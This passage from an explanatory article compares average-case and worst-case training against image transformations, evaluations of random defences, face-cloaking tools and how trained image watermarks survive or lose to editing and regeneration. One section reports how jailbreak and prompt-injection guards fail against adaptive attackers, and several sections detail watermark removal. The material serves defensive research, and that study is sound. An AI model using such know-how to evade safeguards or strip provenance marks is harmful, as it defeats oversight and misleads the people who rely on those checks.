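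Similar training for other systems is less developed. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) proposes using its own attack to train driving systems that combine several cameras. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method for software that tracks a single object, such as the drones' software.

Cars that remember signs already have some protection against hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding only has to restore one good detection during the approach, whereas a defence against false signs has to work every time. A manufacturer could make the car forget signs sooner, but that would make real signs easier to hide.

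Another option is to check whether the tracker's output is plausible. PercepGuard does this by raising an alarm if the box around a tracked object doesn't change shape and position as a pedestrian's would. It flagged 60.7% of Xie and colleagues' original umbrella attacks. They then added the check to their optimisation so that the false box would keep a human shape, and the detection rate fell to 2.8%. This change lowered the attack's score by no more than 2 percentage points on any of the four trackers.

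A second system, VOGUES, also checks the person's pose. It still flagged 52.4% of the adapted attacks, down from 88.8%, but it raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. A drone operator using it would have to accept frequent false alarms or set it to tolerate umbrellas.

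## Why is protection on average not enough against an opponent who chooses?

A safeguard trained to withstand transformations on average can still fail when an opponent picks the transformation, because the opponent needs only one that works. Similarly, an attack that hides a road sign on average can fail against a car that remembers signs, since a single clear view is enough for the car to detect it.

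Let *L*(*w*, *t*) be the loss of a safeguard with weights *w* after a transformation *t*. A designer who follows the EOT recipe chooses *w* to

minimise E[*L*(*w*, *t*)]

where the program draws *t* at random from the distribution *T*. A designer who expects an opponent can instead choose *w* to

minimise max *L*(*w*, *t*)

where the maximum is the largest loss that any transformation in the family causes. In both cases the designer also averages over many training examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe this second goal for image classifiers, with faint changes to the pixels as the family. Researchers call this kind of training adversarial training.

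The second goal ignores the probabilities in *T*, since an opponent can make even a rare edit every time.

### A swap one time in ten

In the earlier two-pixel example, the swap happened half the time, and both goals gave the same answer. Their answers differ if the swap is rarer. Suppose a designer now adds a watermark (*a*, *b*) to the two pixels, again with a length of at most 1. Ordinary editing swaps the pixels one time in ten, and the detector's score is the value of the first pixel it receives.

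The average score is 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*. The best mark for this average points in the direction (0.9, 0.1), and scaling it to length 1 gives about (0.994, 0.110). For the best worst case, the designer maximises the smaller of *a* and *b*, which still gives (0.707, 0.707).

| Mark | Average score under ordinary editing | Score when an opponent always swaps |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ignoring the swap | 0.900 | 0 |
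| (0.994, 0.110), best on average | 0.906 | 0.110 |
| (0.707, 0.707), best in the worst case | 0.707 | 0.707 |

If the detector reports a mark whenever the score is above 0.5, the second mark survives ordinary editing nine times in ten, but an opponent removes it every time. The third mark always survives, but it is weaker when nobody is attacking. If the threshold must be 0.8 to avoid false alarms, the detector never finds the third mark, while it still finds the second nine times in ten under ordinary editing.

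Training on an average over transformations can give the same answer as training on the worst case if the designer picks the right probabilities. In this example, that means swapping the pixels half the time during training. With a real family of transformations, nobody knows in advance which ones to draw more often, and the most damaging ones can change as the weights change. Worst-case training therefore has to search for them at each step.

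Worst-case performance is also harder to measure than average performance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average. But if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Rotated and shifted pictures

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared the two kinds of training on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width or height, a set of transformations small enough to search. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations, and counted a picture as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under every combination.

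They trained classifiers in three ways. Ordinary training used no rotations. Random training applied one random rotation and shift to each picture. Worst-of-10 training applied ten random transformations to each picture, computed the loss on each result, and trained only on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training.

They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

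| Collection | Training | Unaltered | Random transformation | Worst one found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | Random | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
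| ImageNet | Random | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10, random training made the classifier as accurate on randomly transformed pictures as on unaltered ones, but for 41% of the pictures, the search still found a rotation and shift that the classifier got wrong. On ImageNet, random training improved accuracy under the search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training improved accuracy under the search by 21 points with no such loss on unaltered pictures.

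Training on random transformations was nearly enough for handwritten digits, so preparing for the average case sometimes protects well against the worst case too. On ImageNet, training on the worst of ten random transformations still left a 23-point accuracy gap between unaltered pictures and the worst-case ones. Drawing more than ten samples helped very little, according to *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019).

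The measured accuracy also depends heavily on how the tester searches. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack that took 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, ten random tries reduced it to 20.1%, and the full search reduced it to 2.8%. As the angle and position change, the loss rises and falls through many small peaks, and the gradient steps get stuck on a low one. The full search was practical only because three numbers describe each transformation, and it could not cover every possible edit to a picture.

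### Randomness as a defence

Some defences alter each picture at random before classifying it. One 2018 defence enlarged the picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger canvas.

Its designers tested it with an attack optimised over a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They thought covering many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT, which draws new sizes and positions at every step, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted the attack as successful on a picture only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

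The attack works because the defender's random draws, like the light and camera angle for the printed turtle, do not adapt to the attack. The defender also has to keep the alterations fairly mild, or the classifier would stop recognising ordinary pictures. In the same study, seven of nine defences worked mainly by making gradients hard to use, and the study's attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

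In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) hoped that many weak alterations would combine into a strong defence. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the defence drew up to ten alterations for each picture from a pool of 25, including added noise and reduced colour precision. The researchers could defeat each alteration every time when the defence used it alone. With ten at once, the classifier kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet under their attack, compared with 1.5% for a different, adversarially trained classifier. The defence also reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures from 76% to 65%.

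Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that the attack in this test had been too weak. Many of the alterations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used the imitation's gradient instead. Each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but a crop moves parts of a picture much farther than that.

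Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on ten ImageNet categories:

| How the attacker estimated the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% |
| Pretending that the alterations change nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

The original method was the least effective of the three attacks, behind even the crude one that ignored the alterations.

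They then built the strongest random defence they could, using an automated search to tune its alterations. A standard EOT attack lowered its accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%. An improved version, with less noisy gradient estimates and a better optimiser, lowered it to 6.3%. Two existing adversarial training methods, which use no random alterations, kept 37.1% and 33.2% accuracy in the same setting.

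Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy under attack only to 8.7%. The attack simulated in training took 50 steps, while the real one needed more than a thousand before accuracy levelled off, so the classifier was trained against a much weaker attack. The combination reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10, which was better but still below the two methods without randomness.

In its account, NVIDIA also argues that the barrage protects by increasing the computing an attack needs, since running all the researchers' attacks took almost a year on one of its DGX servers. That total covers a whole research project, so it is a poor guide to what a more efficient method would need. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner do not consider a defence more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A large enough computing requirement can still deter real attackers, but the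 designer has to show that better methods will not reduce it.

Averaging can also help a defender who uses it in the simulated attacks during training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, trained a digit classifier against altered pictures that had to fool it across nine crops at once. The classifier kept 95.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.2% for standard adversarial training. Training against attacks on one crop at a time gave 93.4%, so nearly all of this small gain came from attacking the nine crops together.

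### What a fair test requires

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very little use, because the standard attacks were tuned against older defences.

The designer first has to state a threat model precise enough that someone else could prove the claimed protection wrong. For example, they might claim 90% accuracy against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can change each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The tester then has to stay within those limits, since a larger change would not disprove the claim.

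The tester should know everything about the defence except a few secrets that the designer can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the system. New random numbers for each picture qualify as such secrets, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

The tester also has to check that the attack works. If an attacker may change a picture without any limit, the attack should always succeed, so any failure means the attack is faulty. Random guessing also should not beat a gradient attack, but it did in the rotation tests.

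A tester who tries several attacks should count a picture as safe only if none of them fools the classifier. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. The tester would report 50% accuracy against either attack alone, but an opponent who can choose the attack for each picture would fool the classifier every time.

Designers who try to follow this advice still often overestimate their defences. By 2020 nearly all new defences against adversarial examples came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 of them and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the original claim, using simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues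 concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models, where defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones.

### Who can still change their mind

A test can include only the attacks people have already thought of, but a safeguard that its designer cannot change also has to survive attacks invented later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that faintly alter, or "cloak", people's photographs before they post them. If a company collects the cloaked photographs and trains a face-recognition system on them, the system should fail to recognise the person in uncloaked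 pictures.

One standard system misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. But the tools were public, so a company could cloak photographs of other people and train its system to recognise faces despite the cloaks. After this training, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The company's task is easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the cloak cannot adapt to the new system.

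A company that knew nothing about the cloaks could also wait for newer models. The first version of Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 a face-recognition model existed that neither that version nor its later update could fool. LowKey failed against a system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an image model released the same month as LowKey.

Updating the cloak does not help with photographs that a company has already collected. On one model, the newer version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate when a user had cloaked every photograph with it, but 6% when half the photographs had the older cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore argue that there can be no arms race, and that people need legal protection instead. They tested on tidy collections of celebrity pictures with one cloaked user at a time, which may have made recognition easier, but in practice users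 would still have to cloak their photographs before the company responds.

The order reverses when someone alters their appearance in front of the camera, for example by wearing patterned glasses. The operator has to commit to a recognition system first, and the wearer can then adapt to it.

A company that runs a safeguard on its own servers can keep changing it. This matters most for AI services, which face jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that fixed guards that almost completely stopped an unchanging jailbreak attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

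*Rapid Response* (2024) proposes adapting the defence after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak. It measures success on both the original attack and unseen variants, and how often the updated system refuses harmless requests. In *CAITLYN* (2026), AI agents write new rules for detecting injections. An attacker who knew the rules produced 38 variants that evaded them, and one update caught all 38, but the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For a service with a million harmless inputs a day, that would mean 20,000 false alarms instead of 4,000. The attacker could also rewrite the attacks again after the update.

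*What Victims Take Away* (2026) also offers some evidence from live play, in a game where people attack each other's AI systems with prompt injections. After a breach, later attacks of the same kind succeeded 55% of the time if the player left the defence unchanged, and less often if the player changed it. But players decided for themselves whether to respond, so the more careful ones may have been safer anyway.

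Results for software repair are much less encouraging. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of these rounds, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. Many rounds belonged to the same continuing sessions, so the 117 rounds are not independent trials. An attacker who could not read the repair would also have had a harder job, which is one advantage of keeping a safeguard on a private server.

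*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models repeated attack and repair mathematically, assuming that the defender fixes every reported attack by the next round and never loses an earlier fix. Both assumptions are hard to meet, since a defender may recognise an attack without knowing how to stop it, and retraining a model can bring back an old weakness.

The defender also has to notice the attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that guards that store past attacks have no record of new ones, and often miss variants of those they have stored. Another type of guard updates only when an input looks unusual, so a harmful request that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

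## How are image watermarks trained to survive editing?

Image watermarks mostly face ordinary edits such as cropping and compression, so designers usually train them for average performance. In the usual design, which resembles RivaGAN's, an encoder network hides a message in a picture, a distortion layer applies a randomly chosen edit, and a decoder network tries to read the message from the result. Designers train the encoder and decoder together, then discard the distortion layer.

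Let *x* be a picture, *m* a message and *t* an edit drawn at random from the chosen family. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to

minimise E[*ℓ*(Dec(*t*(Enc(*x*, *m*))), *m*) + *λ* *d*(*x*, Enc(*x*, *m*))]

The first term, *ℓ*, measures how wrong the recovered message is. The second, *d*, measures how much the encoder has visibly changed the picture, and *λ* sets how heavily that counts. Gowal and colleagues write nearly the same formula for SynthID-Image, with a fixed limit on *d* instead of a penalty. The terms match those of EOT closely:

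| Part of the formula | Printed turtle | Trained watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What the program adjusts | The colours of one texture | The weights of the encoder and decoder |
| What it samples | Views of the object | Edits, pictures and messages |
| What it averages | Log-probability of the wrong label | Error in the recovered message |
| What limits the change | Colour difference in the rendered view | Difference between the original and marked pictures |
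| What reads the result | A fixed classifier | A decoder that learns alongside the encoder |

The difference in the last row gives the watermark designer a large advantage, because the two networks can learn a way of hiding the watermark that works for both. The visible change is also measured at a different point. For the turtle, it is measured after the transformation, while a watermarked picture has to look good before anyone edits it.

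### From HiDDeN to SynthID

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues introduced this design in *HiDDeN* (2018). They reasoned that if faint changes to a picture can mislead a network, as in adversarial examples, similar changes could carry a message to one. HiDDeN hid 30 bits in pictures 128 pixels wide. Its distortion layer could blur the picture, crop it to 3.5% of its area, imitate JPEG compression, or replace most of the watermarked pixels with the originals.

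Designers usually report bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the decoder reads correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Without edits in training, HiDDeN's decoder did no better than guessing after a crop or JPEG compression. A version trained only on simulated JPEG compression read 85% of bits correctly after real JPEG compression. Another version, trained on all the edits, read 94% when only a random square of marked pixels remained, close to the 97% of a version trained on that edit alone. The version trained on all the edits did much worse on JPEG compression, with an accuracy of 63% according to *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021).

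StegaStamp hides 100 bits in a picture, and its designers simulated printing the picture and photographing the print during training. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) describes a similar watermark that is even closer to the printed turtle, because its distortion layer uses 3D rendering, an idea its designers took from adversarial attacks.

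Current systems train on much longer lists of edits. Meta's *Pixel Seal*, which hides 256 bits, uses crops, resizing, rotation, brightness and contrast changes, and compression. For SynthID-Image, Gowal and colleagues picked 30 basic edits that anyone can make on a phone and that leave the content recognisable, including photo filters and pasted text or logos. They found that earlier lists had often left out simple edits such as flips, small rotations and some kinds of noise.

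They then compared SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, with several public systems on 10,000 photographs. The table gives bit accuracy in percent. WAM and Video Seal are from Meta, and TrustMark is from Adobe.

| System | Bits | All 30 edits, random strength | Spatial edits, random strength | Combined edits, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
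| WAM | 32 | 90.6 | 79.8 | 71.9 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 60.5 |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 87.3 | 69.4 | 58.2 |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 85.0 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

StegaStamp recovered over 99% of bits after colour changes or added noise, but only 62% after spatial edits. People rarely photograph a print upside down or in mirror image, so its training probably included few examples of either.

The comparison probably favors SynthID-O, because Google's team chose the test edits and built the system with them in mind. "Full strength" also means that each edit was at its most severe setting, which is not always the most damaging one. Gowal and colleagues note that a small rotation can be harder for a network to handle than a quarter turn.

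High bit accuracy does not guarantee that the whole message will be decoded correctly. If each of 136 bits has a 99.59% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole message is right only about 57% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged images, which would make that figure higher. Designers can also add redundant bits that let the decoder correct some errors, but Gowal and colleagues did not include them in this test.

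### Why JPEG is difficult

JPEG is the most common lossy compression for pictures online. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, one for each of 64 patterns from coarse to fine. It then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result.

Suppose one of these numbers is 23 and the step size is 10. The file stores 2, which becomes 20 when someone opens the picture. If the encoder raises the 23 to 24, the result is still 20, so the gradient is zero. At 25 the result jumps to 30. The encoder has to push enough numbers across such boundaries for the watermark to survive. The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, where a mark is also hardest to see.

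Zhu and colleagues replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth imitation that set most of the fine patterns to zero and left 25 of the 64 numbers for brightness, and 9 for each colour channel, unchanged. An encoder can do well against this imitation by hiding the message in the unchanged numbers, but real JPEG rounds those too. *Image Generation Network for Covert Transmission in Online Social Network* (2022) adds that real step sizes vary with the quality setting and the picture, so networks can overfit to a fixed imitation.

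One remedy is to train the decoder separately. In 2019 Liu and colleagues trained both networks without any edits, froze the encoder, and then trained the decoder alone on images with real distortions. Because the gradient never has to pass through the edit, this method works with any edit, even one from an app whose workings are secret. But the encoder never learns where compression damages the image.

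Jia and colleagues combined the two approaches by randomly choosing real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no edit for each small batch of training images. They tested four kinds of training against real JPEG compression, using quality 50 whenever the training included real JPEG. Lower quality settings mean heavier compression, and the figures are bit accuracies in percent.

| Training | Quality 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
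|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation JPEG only | 63.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| No edits, then decoder alone on real JPEG | 85.8 | 72.8 | 66.3 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| Imitation JPEG, then decoder alone on real JPEG | 94.5 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 68.7 | 57.7 |
| Real, imitation and no edit, mixed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 71.5 |

All four marks were equally faint, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 40 decibels (dB), which means a typical pixel changed by about 1% of the brightness range. HiDDeN reached its 85% with a mark roughly three times as strong, at about 30 dB, which may explain why imitation JPEG did so much worse here.

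Jia and colleagues argue that training needs the imitation of JPEG to carry gradients back to the encoder, and real JPEG to stop the decoder from overfitting. Their results support the second claim better than the first. In another test at quality 50, the decoder misread 0.004% of bits after training on the full mixture. Leaving out real JPEG raised the error rate to 36%, but leaving out the imitation raised it only to 0.008%. Unedited batches also carry gradients to the encoder, and these were apparently almost enough to train it.

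*END²* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses two decoders so that it can train on real edits instead of imitations of them. The teacher decoder reads the undamaged marked picture and passes gradients back to the encoder, while the student decoder reads the same picture after a real edit. An extra loss term pulls the student's internal representation of the damaged picture towards the teacher's representation of the undamaged one. The decoders swap roles after every batch, and training also blends a little of the student's weights into the teacher's at each step, so that both learn from damaged pictures.

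Sun and colleagues trained the two-decoder system at JPEG quality 50 and tested it on real JPEG compression with marks of 38 dB. They compared it with methods including the straight-through shortcut, which skips the compression step when passing the gradient back.

| Training | Quality 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decoders | 99.95 | 94.4 | 83.4 | 68.2 | 55.2 |
| Straight-through shortcut | 99.8 | 96.4 | 80.4 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
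| Decoder trained separately | 74.6 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| Many edits, including imitation JPEG | 69.0 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 51.5 |

On JPEG alone, the second decoder adds little to the much simpler shortcut until compression is so heavy that both methods lose much of the message. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) also used the shortcut in *Deep Boosting Robustness of DNN-based Image Watermarking via DBMARK*, with a different network that misread only 0.0018% of bits after JPEG. The two-decoder design had a clearer advantage when Sun and colleagues trained on a mixture of edits. It read 94.6% of bits correctly on average, compared with 92.4% for the shortcut, even though its mark was only about a quarter as strong.

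Sun and colleagues did not include MBRS's mixed training in their JPEG test. In its own test, MBRS scored higher at JPEG quality 30 with a fainter watermark, but the two teams used different training images and message lengths.

The compression quality used in training also matters, so a designer has to decide how much compression to expect. Jia and colleagues found that training on quality 10 instead of 50 cut errors at quality 10 from 26% to 15%, but raised them at quality 50 from 0.03% to 0.19%.

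### When training the decoder makes things worse

Separate training did better than imitation JPEG in Jia and colleagues' test, but they did not report how well the decoder read compressed pictures before its extra training. Bistroń and Piotrowski compared decoders before and after extra training in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026). They trained an encoder and decoder to hide and read 64 bits without any edits, froze the encoder, and then trained copies of the decoder further on different edits.

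The original decoder misread 28.8% of bits at JPEG quality 75, while a copy trained on real JPEG at qualities from 75 to 95 misread 39.5%. Another copy, trained on real video compression, also got worse at the settings used in its training. The training procedure worked, because a copy trained on blur and colour changes cut its errors on mild blur from 1.6% to 0.01%. That copy also cut errors from black and white specks, which were not in its training, from 40% to 8%. When the training also included JPEG, the decoder misread 45% of bits after the specks, compared with 40% without any extra training.

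Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that compression destroyed the information before it reached the decoder, so there was little to learn. They suggest that trying to learn it anyway added noise to the training. They tested only one decoder architecture, but their explanation fits the success of systems whose encoders are trained on edits. Video Seal, for example, first trains the encoder and decoder on edits, then trains the decoder further. Its designers report that this second phase improves accuracy, including after video compression.

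### Edits that nobody listed

All these remedies still depend on a list of edits. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) reports that the list doesn't have to be complete, because training on some edits can help against others of the same general type.

In 2020 Luo and colleagues replaced the list with a third network that generates distortions and is trained alongside the other two to make the decoder fail. This makes the method closer to worst-case training than to EOT. The survey *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the method beat HiDDeN on several edits that had not appeared in training, including changes of hue, saturation and size. A HiDDeN model trained on one specific edit still did better on that edit. The survey calls this a minor drawback, because real users make many kinds of edits.

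Training still covers only the distortions that the third network can produce. RivaGAN used a similar network that could change each pixel only slightly, and redrawing the picture still removed the watermark.

A network can also learn to copy an edit whose workings are unknown, using pictures from before and after the edit. *SepMark* (2023) describes one such system, called FIN. Its designers use it as the distortion layer during training, and later run it in reverse to undo some of the damage before the decoder reads the picture. They don't need to know how a photo filter works, but they still have to choose which filter to copy.

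*Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (2025) uses a decoder with few layers instead of fitting the networks to a set of distortions. Such a decoder is naturally less sensitive to small changes in its input than a deep one. Its designers tested the method on about a dozen types of distortion.

### Robustness, capacity and visible damage

An image watermark should survive editing, carry many bits and stay invisible, but these goals conflict. *Pixel Seal* explains that training for invisibility alone favors having no mark at all, while training for robustness alone produces a very visible one. Training for both from the start often produces a mark that the decoder cannot read. *Pixel Seal* therefore starts with a strong, visible mark and trains only for accuracy, then fades the mark while another network tries to tell marked images from unmarked ones.

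The trade between robustness and visibility is easy to measure, because a designer can multiply the encoder's changes by any factor after training. Jia and colleagues did this with one of their models:

| Strength | PSNR | Accuracy at JPEG quality 50 | Quality 30 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46.5 dB | 88.2% | 80.2% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 42.0 dB | 98.7% | 91.4% | 66.8% |
| 1.4 | 39.1 dB | 99.96% | 96.0% | 73.8% |
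| 2.0 | 36.0 dB | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 81.7% |

PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice, since it counts a change in clear sky the same as a change in grass. Gowal and colleagues relied more on human judgement, asking people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures and collecting 10,000 ratings for each system. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most. People rated some TrustMark and Video Seal models poorly despite their good PSNR scores.

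Capacity has a less direct effect. Bistroń and Piotrowski studied watermarks that divide a picture 256 pixels wide into a grid and store one bit in each square, so a longer message needs smaller squares. They trained four versions without any edits. All four read over 99.9% of bits from unedited pictures, but their accuracy after editing was very different:

| Message | Square width | JPEG quality 90 | Rotation by 10 degrees | Crop to 80% of the area |
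|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 32 pixels | 88.9% | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| 256 bits | 16 pixels | 80.7% | 56.1% | 62.7% |
| 1,024 bits | 8 pixels | 63.3% | 50.9% | 53.9% |
| 16,384 bits | 2 pixels | 54.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Compression weakens the mark, but cropping and rotation mostly move it, so the decoder reads each bit from the wrong square. In the 64-bit version, halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the pixels by almost the same amount, but the decoder misread 0.01% of bits after the brightness change and 49% after the crop. Training the decoder further on rotations barely helped. Even at 5 degrees, which was within the training range, errors fell only from 2.1% to 1.8%.

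Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that accuracy after rotation depends on the size of the squares, not the number of bits. They tested this by putting four bits in each 8-pixel square instead of one, which hardly changed the accuracy. But accuracy with one bit per square was already close to chance, so it could hardly have fallen further.

A designer can avoid the grid problem by spreading each bit over the whole picture. Jia and colleagues' first model stored each bit in one area and misread 46% of bits after a crop to 3.5% of the picture. A version that spread the bits out misread 4%, although it carried 30 bits instead of 64. SynthID-O was 99.8% accurate after spatial edits, so not all trained watermarks have this weakness.

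Bigger networks can add capacity too. Meta's ChunkySeal hides 1,024 bits with about the same robustness and image quality as its 256-bit predecessor. According to Bistroń and Piotrowski, this took an encoder about 90 times larger, which hides information in colour as well as brightness. ChunkySeal's reported tests covered only rotations up to 10 degrees and crops that kept at least 77% of the image area.

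Extra bits can even help when a detector only needs to check whether a picture carries a known mark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) counts a Pixel Seal mark as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits match. Random bits would pass this test less than once in a hundred trillion tries. With a 32-bit message, the same rule would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 286. Both figures hold only if the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips. Gowal and colleagues warn that with real decoders they do not, so they set their thresholds using large collections of unmarked pictures instead.

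A designer may also be unable to strengthen the mark when messages are very long. In Bistroń and Piotrowski's 64-bit version, a 50% increase in strength cut errors at JPEG quality 75 from 28.8% to 24.6%, and the message stayed readable in unedited pictures. In the 16,384-bit version, an increase of only 25% raised errors on unedited pictures from 0.06% to 2.7%. They attribute this to pixels reaching the limits of the brightness range, where any further change is cut off. They left out edits that redraw the picture, because those replace the material that carries the mark instead of weakening or moving it.

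## What happens to a trained watermark when the image is regenerated?

Regeneration, the attack that defeated RivaGAN, usually works in two stages. The attacker first adds random noise, which obscures the picture's faintest details, and then uses a generative model to fill in plausible new ones. The model has learned from other pictures what fur and brickwork usually look like, so it draws ordinary fur and brickwork in place of the original details, which removes any watermark hidden in them.

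Cropping and compression move or weaken a mark but leave some of it for a decoder to read. Bistroń and Piotrowski describe a regenerated picture as a different image with the same meaning. They also point out that there is a limit to the damage JPEG can do, whereas regeneration gets more effective as generative models improve, even if the attacker does nothing new.

The replacement is rarely complete, though. Coarse features such as the outline of a face have to survive, or the picture would be useless, and a strong enough mark can survive with them. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on this. Let *r* be the size of the mark, as it appears in the model's internal description of the picture, divided by the size of the added noise. If a detector wrongly flags a share *a* of unmarked pictures, then after regeneration it misses at least this share of marked ones:

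Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) − *r*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *a* is 1% and the mark is as large as the noise, no detector can find more than about 9% of the marked pictures, even one trained on regenerated pictures. If the mark is four times as large as the noise, the limit rises to about 95%. A larger mark therefore forces the attacker to add more noise, which changes the picture more.

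### Detection before and after

Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks, none of which was trained against regeneration, on 500 photographs and 500 AI-made pictures. The detectors found every mark before regeneration. Regeneration removed over 99% of the marks from two of the systems. It could also remove 98% of the marks from a third, RivaGAN, while keeping the picture above 30 dB, meaning a typical pixel changed by about 3% of the brightness range. The fourth system, StegaStamp, lost its marks only to much heavier regeneration, which also did more damage to the picture.

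*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark that tests StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring against 26 attacks. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from. Its detector runs the generator backwards from the image to estimate that noise, then looks for the pattern.

The table shows the share of watermarked images detected at a 0.1% false positive rate, averaged over mild and severe versions of each change. The last column scores the damage to the image. A score of 0.1 means less damage than in 90% of the benchmark's attacked images, and 0.9 means more damage than in 90% of them.

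| Change | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% | 0.45–0.46 |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 0.62–0.65 |
| One regeneration | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Four regenerations in a row | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 0.44–0.48 |
| Adversarial change made with the generator's own encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.23–0.25 |

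Stable Signature trained its decoder on crops, and the decoder found nearly every mark after cropping. One regeneration erased almost all of the marks, although it damaged the pictures only slightly more than JPEG compression did. The mark comes from the last stage of the image generator, which turns a compressed description into pixels. Regeneration replaces that stage with another model's, which adds no mark.

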